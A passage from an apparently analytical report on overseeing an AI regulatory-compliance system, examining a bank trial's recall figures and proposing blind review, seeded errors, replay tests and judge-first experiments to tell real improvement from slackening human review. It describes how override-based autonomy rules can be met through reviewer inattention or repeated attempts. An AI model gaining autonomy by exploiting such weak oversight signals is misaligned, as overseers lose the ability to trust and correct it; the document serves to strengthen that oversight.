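Recall is better evidence because it depends on a search that didn't start from the system's findings. It also barely changes when analysts confirm false findings. If 300 of the 1,127 confirmed gaps were false, precision would be 66.5% instead of 90.7%, but recall would fall only from 96.0% to 94.6%.

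Guo and colleagues calculated the 96.0% by dividing the 1,127 confirmed gaps by those gaps plus the 47 that only the manual process found. This leaves out any gaps that both processes missed. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals, can estimate how many there are from the overlap between two searches. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after inspectors have read a program or design.

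The system found 1,127 gaps, 24 of which the manual process had not flagged, so both found 1,103. Adding the 47 that only the manual process found gives it a total of 1,150. The system caught 1,103 of those 1,150, or 95.9%. If the manual process was as likely to find a gap that the system missed as one that it caught, its 1,150 gaps are a fair sample of all gaps, and the system's overall recall was also about 95.9%. The estimated total is then

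1,127 × 1,150 ÷ 1,103 ≈ 1,175.

Together, the two searches found 1,174 different gaps, so this estimate implies that only about one gap was missed by both. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that corrects a small bias, and that version also produces an estimate of 1,175.

The count of 24 is a little doubtful. The paper reports that the system raised 31 findings the manual process had not flagged, of which analysts confirmed 24 and presumably rejected seven. The other 109 rejected findings would then have to be false gaps that the manual process had also flagged, which seems unlikely. But the same method would still put the system's recall at 95.0% if it had found 240 real gaps that the manual process missed, instead of 24.

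### Gaps that both would miss

The weak point is the assumption that the two searches were independent. Both are likely to have trouble finding the same gaps, such as those that depend on a duty the regulation implies but does not state. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in counting cases of disease.

According to the French review, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report the case elsewhere. A case missing from one source is therefore more likely to be missing from the other, which makes the estimated total too low.

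Guo and colleagues tested how much shared blind spots could matter. They estimate that recall would fall only to 95.6% even if the manual process found just 90% of gaps. But this assumes that people find 90% of the gaps the system misses, which may not hold if people and the system share blind spots. The researchers also report only a weak correlation (0.18) between the system's confidence and how hard the gaps were for people to detect. The correlation is based on the 47 gaps that the manual process found, so it is limited evidence about gaps that nobody found.

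Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that data from two overlapping lists can't show whether the lists are independent. They recommend recalculating the total under different degrees of dependence, expressed as an odds ratio. Here the ratio is the odds that the manual process finds a gap the system caught, divided by the odds that it finds one the system missed. The ratio is 1 if the manual process and the system find gaps independently.

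| Odds ratio | Gaps that both missed | Total gaps | System's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,175 | 95.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 1,176 | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,184 | 95.2% |
| 50 | 51 | 1,225 | 92.0% |

An odds ratio of 50 is far higher than the ratio of about 2 that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider a large dependence in their study of deaths in the Kosovo war. It would mean that the manual process found 98% of the gaps the system caught but only 48% of those it missed. But 50 gaps that neither the system nor the manual process could detect, only 4% of the total, would be enough to produce it. Recall of about 92% is therefore a reasonable pessimistic estimate, though the true figure could be lower.

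The evidence for the monthly rise in recall is weaker than the evidence for its overall level. If findings were spread evenly across the months, the number of gaps that only the manual process caught fell from about 18 in month 1 to about 8 in month 4. The system may have missed fewer gaps, or the manual reviewers may have searched less carefully. Less careful searching could explain the whole change only if the reviewers had become less than half as good at finding the system's misses, which is a large drop in three months.

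### Explanations for the trend

The system changed during the trial. Guo and colleagues detected three occasions when incoming documents differed from the training data, and in response they retrained the system twice and fixed the document-reading software once. In one case, a Basel III amendment contained unusually complicated conditions, and the system's average confidence on the affected documents fell to 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. Monitoring flagged the problem within six hours, and the team retrained the system within 48. But they say this restored performance to its earlier level, which would better explain why results didn't get worse than why they improved every month. Without the dates of both retrainings, readers can't check whether the override rate fell after them.

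Better-targeted checking is a good explanation for the rise in overrides per re-verified output. By month 4, analysts concentrated on severe findings and those that involved several regulatory frameworks. The system's write-ups are less reliable when a duty depends on many other provisions. The source text supported 97.1% of statements for duties with no cross-references, but 84.6% for those with three or more. Analysts who focused on complicated findings would therefore reject a larger share of what they checked, even if the system hadn't changed.

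Easier updates could have improved precision, recall and the override rate together. Basel III documents were the hardest for the system and securities filings the easiest, so a monthly breakdown by framework would partly test this explanation, but the paper doesn't give one.

The evidence on analysts' habits is mixed. In the first two weeks, 34% of analysts accepted outputs without independent verification. The bank then required the system's confidence scores to be displayed and ran weekly exercises with seeded errors, and by month 3 "uncritical acceptance" had fallen to 12%. It also published weekly comparisons of the system's accuracy with that of the manual process, including failures, which gave analysts a sound reason to trust the system more.

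This counts against the idea that analysts stopped paying attention. But uncritical acceptance and re-verification both fell, so the two measures must capture different things. Analysts may have given most outputs some thought without going back to the regulation and the policy. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the seeded errors analysts found, so we don't know how many errors this kind of review catches.

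Some real improvement seems more likely than not, mainly because of the trend in recall, although easier updates could also explain that trend. The fall in the override rate is almost no evidence of improvement, since the drop in re-verification could have produced all of it.

### The 47 missed gaps and the planned audit

Of the 47 gaps that only the manual process caught, 3 were critical, 11 major, 19 moderate and 14 minor. Almost half came from chains of Basel III amendments, even though the bank required human review of all Basel III documents. Another 14 were duties that MiFID II implied but did not state.

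Phase 4 keeps human review for critical and major findings, but that review wouldn't catch any of these 14 serious gaps, because the system raised no finding for them. The bank knows about them only because it was still running the manual process, and the projected analyst budget of $9,000 a month leaves little money to continue it.

In the trial, the manual process missed 24 known gaps in four months and the system missed 47, so relying on the system alone would mean about six more missed gaps a month. Phase 4 would save $24,800 a month compared with the manual process. As a rough estimate, it would therefore pay only if each additional missed gap cost the bank less than about $4,300 on average, assuming the gaps missed by the system and by people are equally serious.

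For the later phases, Guo and colleagues plan to continue the weekly exercises and audit a random 5% of low-severity outputs. Doerfler and colleagues show why random selection is valuable. A random sample is independent of the system by design, even when the system's coverage is uneven. It therefore solves the main problem with the capture–recapture estimate, provided that the reviewers recognise the gaps they encounter.

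But the sample has to include cleared items, and a plan to audit "low-severity outputs" may leave them out, since the system doesn't assign them a severity. Even if the plan includes them, a 5% sample is small. If each finding came from a different update, about 8,600 updates in the trial raised no finding, and the audit would cover 430 of them. On average, it would find two or three missed gaps if the system's recall were 96%, and about five if it were 92%, so four months of auditing would often fail to distinguish between the two recall rates.

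## Tests that separate a better system from less careful review

The bank trial couldn't show why overrides fell, because most of its measures came from the same analysts whose checking had changed. To find the cause, a firm has to measure the system and the analysts separately. Four tests can help: blind second review, seeded errors, a replay of settled cases, and an experiment that varies whether analysts see the system's output before or after they judge an item.

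An earlier invented example helps compare them. At first, the system was wrong on 12% of outputs, and analysts checked 80% of outputs and overrode 90% of the errors they checked. The override rate then fell from 10% to 5%, either because the system's error rate fell to 4.9% or because analysts checked only 40% of outputs.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the same item without seeing the system's conclusion or the first analyst's decision. The firm draws a random sample of the outputs shown to analysts, including those they accepted, and gives the reviewer the same regulation, policy or customer file. Cleared items that nobody reviews need a separate audit sample. If the reviewer's judgement differs from the system's, a third person decides which is right without knowing which came from the system.

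This test estimates the system's error rate without relying on the first analyst. In the example, a sample of 400 outputs would contain about 48 errors at the start. A later sample would contain about 20 if the system had improved, but still about 48 if analysts were only checking less carefully. For 48 and 20 errors, the 95% intervals for the error rate are roughly 9% to 16% and 3% to 8%, which don't overlap. With samples of 100, the intervals would overlap, and the firm could easily miss a real improvement.

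The test also shows how many errors the first analyst let through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for past cases, in which people with enough time and resources establish the right answer and the firm compares that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

The main drawback of blind review is the time it takes. Analysts in the ComplianceNLP trial averaged 47 minutes per update by hand, so 400 blind reviews at that pace would take about 313 hours, plus time to settle disagreements.

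If blind review finds fewer errors, the system could have improved or the cases could have become easier. Blind review also misses problems that both the system and the reviewer overlook. Regular users may have adopted the system's standards, so the firm should also use some reviewers who don't work with the system, and give them a few items that experts decided before the firm introduced it.

### Seeded errors

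A seeded error is a known mistake that the firm places among real outputs. The firm might change a confirmed finding's severity from "major" to "minor" and put it in an analyst's queue. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend this as "habituation testing" in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC. In their version, the firm blocks each false proposal before it can take effect.

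The seeded-error test measures the chance that an analyst catches an error, which depends on how many outputs analysts check and how well they check them. In the example, analysts would catch 72% of seeded errors at the start. That rate would stay at 72% if only the system had improved, but would fall to 36% if analysts had halved their checking. The firm should also track how often analysts reject correct outputs, since an analyst who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

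A small sample of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If analysts catch 45 of 50, the rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. A drop to 42 of 50 in the next quarter could easily be chance. Fifty seeded errors are enough to detect a drop from 72% to 36%, but not to judge individual analysts. With 12 analysts, each would see about four, and one who caught all four could still have a true catch rate of about half.

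Seeds are easy to run but harder to write well. On L1 AML Bench, most models' wrong decisions came mainly from misjudged evidence, so a seed with a misquoted number would test for the wrong kind of mistake. The system's own past errors make better seeds. The firm should keep its seeds confidential and rotate them, as Ghanem advises for test sets.

The ICO's *Human review* also suggests a version of this test, in which "mystery shopping exercises" use deliberately misleading information to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

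### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports routinely use seeded errors to test baggage screeners. Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot them. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's belongings and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require TIP. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

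Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. When weighted to match the airport's normal mix of images, 34% looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the weapon badly or because no attacker would leave it there (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

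Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so screeners would probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the scores can be used to compare screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test. For a compliance department, this suggests relying more on changes in the catch rate than on its level, provided the seeds stay equally difficult.

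Frequent fakes can also make detection look better than it is. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there.

Suppose a compliance team handles 2,000 outputs a month, of which 10 contain a serious error. If the firm adds 90 seeded errors a month, serious errors become ten times as common, and analysts will probably look harder than usual. If it adds only 10 a month, the work feels more normal, but collecting 50 results takes five months.

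Airports partly avoid this problem by projecting threats all the time. They do this because it should help screeners notice real threats, so the higher frequency is part of their normal work. A compliance department that seeds errors continuously could benefit in the same way. Occasional exercises that analysts know about show what they can catch when they are trying, which may be much more than they normally catch.

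A rising catch rate in the first few months of seeding may reflect familiarity with the test as well as better everyday review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose code sometimes contained a defect that gave no visible sign. They resolved 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, but the two rounds included only 71 such cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

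### Replaying settled cases

In a replay test, the firm runs every new version of the system on a fixed set of old cases for which experts have settled the correct answers. The cases must not appear in the system's training data or its stored examples. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the firm should run each case several times.

Running the old and new versions on the same past cases is the most direct test of whether the system itself has changed, because today's analysts and caseload don't affect the results. Suppose the old version gets 36 of 300 cases wrong and the new version gets 15 wrong, having fixed 27 errors and introduced 6. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. Someone should still read the six new errors, since one of them may be a critical gap that the old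 version caught.

If the system's score on labelled cases hasn't changed but the override rate has halved, the analysts or the cases must have changed. Guo and colleagues retrained their system twice during the trial and had 423 labelled pairs of obligations and policies. Published scores on those pairs from before and after each retraining would show much more about the system than the monthly override rates do.

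Running a replay takes little work, but building the set takes as much expert time as a blind review of the same size. The set also becomes outdated because it lacks new laundering schemes, and when a rule changes, experts have to settle the affected cases again.

Repeated use weakens the test too. If developers keep only the versions that score well, some will pass because they happen to suit those 300 cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that, for a class of pass marks, a program that learns only whether each attempt passed can eventually get a version promoted even though it is no better, unless the pass mark rises enough to account for earlier promotions. A firm can guard against this by keeping part of the set hidden from developers and regularly adding newly settled cases.

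### Changing the order of judgement

The last test shows how much the system's output influences analysts. For a random share of items, analysts record their own judgement before they see the output, and can then revise that judgement. For the rest, they see the output first, as usual. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes collecting a judgement before showing advice as a classic method in research on advice, where comparing a person's initial and final answers shows how much the advice influenced them.

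*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this comparison with pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample alone and then with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, so someone who had estimated 20% would go to about 30% if the AI suggested 40%. They moved further under time pressure. Moving towards advice isn't a mistake if the advice is good, so a firm also needs to know which outputs were right.

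In the running example, analysts who carefully judged every sampled item before seeing the system's output would disagree with the system on about 12.6% of items. If the system improved, this disagreement rate would fall to about 6.3%. If the system stayed the same and analysts started checking less of its output, the disagreement rate would stay near 12.6% while the ordinary override rate fell to 5%.

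Ghanem proposes a related experiment to test the hypothesis that reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors as the machine when they see its verdict first. Ghanem would consider this refuted if the order made no measurable difference.

Judging an item before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, and people tend to dislike it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 199 participants in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance. Participants rated the most effective designs worst. At the ComplianceNLP trial's average times, each judge-first item would take about 35 extra minutes.

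The experiment can also change how much people rely on AI advice, which is what it is meant to measure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, studied trials in which people have AI advice for some decisions and not others. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people adapt over time. If people rely on advice more as they see more of it, a trial that gives advice for half of their decisions will produce less reliance than giving it for all of them.

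Suppose analysts accept 20% of wrong findings when they first start seeing the system's output before they judge, and 50% after months of always seeing it first. If acceptance grows in proportion to exposure, analysts who see the output first only half the time would accept about 35%, and a firm relying on that figure would underestimate how many wrong findings analysts accept when they always see the output first.

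Wang and Baiocchi instead suggest starting and stopping assistance for different people at different times. Comparing long-term users with people who have just started shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost access with people who never had it shows whether skills have changed. The design needs at least twice as many people as time periods. A team of 12 could cover six periods, but with only one analyst on each schedule, which is far too few for a reliable answer. The design also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout.

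A small team can run a simpler test by having analysts judge a random 5% of items before they see the system's output. They still see the output first on the other 95%, so their habits stay close to normal. A team with 2,000 items a month would judge 100 of them this way, which would take about 58 extra hours.

### What each explanation predicts

Each of the four main explanations for a falling override rate predicts a different combination of results.

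| Explanation | Blind second review | Seeded errors | Replay of settled cases | Disagreement when analysts judge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | Fewer system errors | Same catch rate | Better score | Falls |
| Less checking | Same number of system errors, but more get past analysts | Lower catch rate | Same score | Stays the same |
| Easier cases | Fewer system errors | Same catch rate | Same score | Falls |
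| Shifted standards | Same number of system errors if reviewers come from outside, but more get past analysts | Lower only for errors that the new standard excuses | Same score | Falls |

A department will often have both a better system and less careful review. If the replay score improves while the seeded-error catch rate falls, the system has got better and analysts are checking less. The firm then needs the blind review to find out whether more or fewer errors now get past both the system and the analysts.

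If a firm can run only two of these tests at first, it should choose seeded errors and the replay. Both are easy to repeat, and together they distinguish a better system from less careful review. But neither measures the current error rate on live work, so a firm that wants to withdraw human review also needs a blind review.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Several published rules for widening autonomy rely mainly on how often people correct the system. One of the most precise is in Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice (June 2026), which measures corrections over windows with equal numbers of outputs. Promotion requires a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, a passing quality score where a validated one exists, and a person's authorisation. Too many corrections trigger automatic demotion.

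The correction rate can meet both conditions just because analysts are paying less attention. In the table below, the system's error rate stays at 12%, and the only change is that analysts check fewer outputs.

| Window | Outputs checked | Correction rate | Wrong outputs that survive review | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 2 | 60% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 54% |
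| 3 | 50% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 27% |

With a ceiling of 5%, the system qualifies in window 4, when review is at its worst.

A system can also meet the conditions by chance. If the true correction rate stays at 4% and each window contains 100 outputs, the latest window's rate will be both within the ceiling and lower than the rate three windows earlier about 40% of the time. The firm can also try again after every window, which gives the system more chances to pass without improving.

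The quality score could block a bad promotion, but the rule skips this condition if no validated score exists. In Weber and Taneja's demonstration, a language model did the scoring, and they don't report how well its scores agreed with human judgement. Human authorisation adds little protection if the person deciding sees only the same falling correction rate.

Weber and Taneja rightly advise monitoring reviewers' engagement and running occasional seeded checks, but the formal rule doesn't include either. If the rule also set a minimum catch rate for seeded errors, the system in the example above would not qualify, because its reviewers catch only 27% of them.

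Activity logs are a weaker way to monitor engagement. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject an output and how often they open the evidence. These records are useful but can be hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers also took longer, possibly because they had a backlog or put off routine work, so a firm that tracked only review time might have concluded that they had become more careful.

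### IDC's 98% agreement signal

*Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the technology research and consulting firm IDC, proposes a simpler signal for compliance work. It suggests that human review can be reduced when people agree with the system at least 98% of the time over a "statistically significant" volume, with no overrides on high-severity matters.

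In IDC's example, a system handles 1,240 invoice exceptions and staff change 15 of them, for an agreement rate of 98.8%. If analysts checked only 10% of the outputs from the system in the table above, its agreement rate would be 98.7%, even though 12% of its outputs were wrong.

The condition about high-severity overrides is worse because it rewards inattention. A serious error delays the promotion only if an analyst catches it, so a manager who wants the savings has a reason to hope for less careful review.

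IDC also requires sustained accuracy and a complete audit trail, and it limits promotion to the exact activity tested. An independent measure of accuracy would answer most of these objections. But IDC calls a sustained fall in overrides "the strongest available evidence" for promotion and considers it more reliable than any single accuracy measurement. The ComplianceNLP trial suggests the opposite, since less checking could explain the whole fall in its override rate.

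IDC doesn't explain why the threshold should be 98%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly criticizes a practitioner's proposal to widen autonomy when people approve 95% of outputs unchanged, because no measurement supports it. The paper recommends first choosing the smallest difference in performance that would change the decision, then calculating how many observations are needed to detect it.

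### A sounder rule for promotion and demotion

A better rule would use the override rate only as supporting evidence and base the decision on the tests.

| Evidence | Before promotion | After promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | The highest plausible error rate is below the point where review pays for itself | Restore review if the error rate in continuing random samples rises above that point |
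| Seeded errors | The lowest plausible catch rate is above a set minimum | If the rate falls on work still under review, stop further promotions and repair the review process |
| Replay of settled cases | The new version does at least as well as the old one, with no new serious errors | Restore review if a later version fails |
| Scope | All the evidence concerns one type of finding and one version of the system | Restore review after a material change until the tests have been repeated |

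Under the expected-cost rule, the break-even error rate for a minor finding with a $2,000 loss was 2.5%. If about 120 blind reviews found no errors, the firm could claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2.5%. It could instead plan a larger sample that allows for a few errors, as with audit samples.

For a $50,000 loss, the break-even rate was 0.1%, and showing that a system stays below it takes about 3,000 clean reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that some systems will never handle enough cases to provide such evidence. For those systems, a perfect record so far doesn't justify autonomy, and people should keep reviewing the work.

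A person should still authorise each promotion, preferably someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings. The firm also needs to pay for random checks as long as the system acts alone. *Making Agents More Consistent* suggests funding them with a percentage of the savings from automation, which would make them harder to cut when budgets are tight.

Demotion should be faster than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, recommends at least three, five and eight review cycles for its successive promotions. A critical error causes demotion immediately, as does an excessive error rate in two consecutive cycles, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI coding agents, makes demotion automatic when replayed tests or evidence from live use cross a threshold.

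A single serious error is a sensible reason to pause, but not always to start again. A system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs will make about two a month if it produces 2,000 outputs a month, even when it is working as expected. The firm could restore review for that type of finding while someone looks for the cause, then decide whether the error rate is still within the limit it accepted.

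Changes to the system call for a stricter approach because they make earlier evidence less relevant. Hsu and colleagues propose that each claim of reliability list the changes that would void it, such as a new use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control or a model update that could alter tested behaviour. For a compliance system, the list should also include changes to the regulation it checks against.

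Demotion works only if the firm has people to take the work back. If a tier produces 2,000 findings a month and each takes 12 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 400 hours. The ICO suggests planning for a return to manual or partly manual work, and *HAIF* treats a shortage of review capacity as a sufficient reason for demotion. Without that capacity, the findings go to analysts who have no time to read them. Hsu and colleagues classify a system by how its reviewers behave, so they would not count this as restored oversight. They put a system in a more autonomous tier if its approval logs show that people accept outputs by reflex, whatever its settings require.
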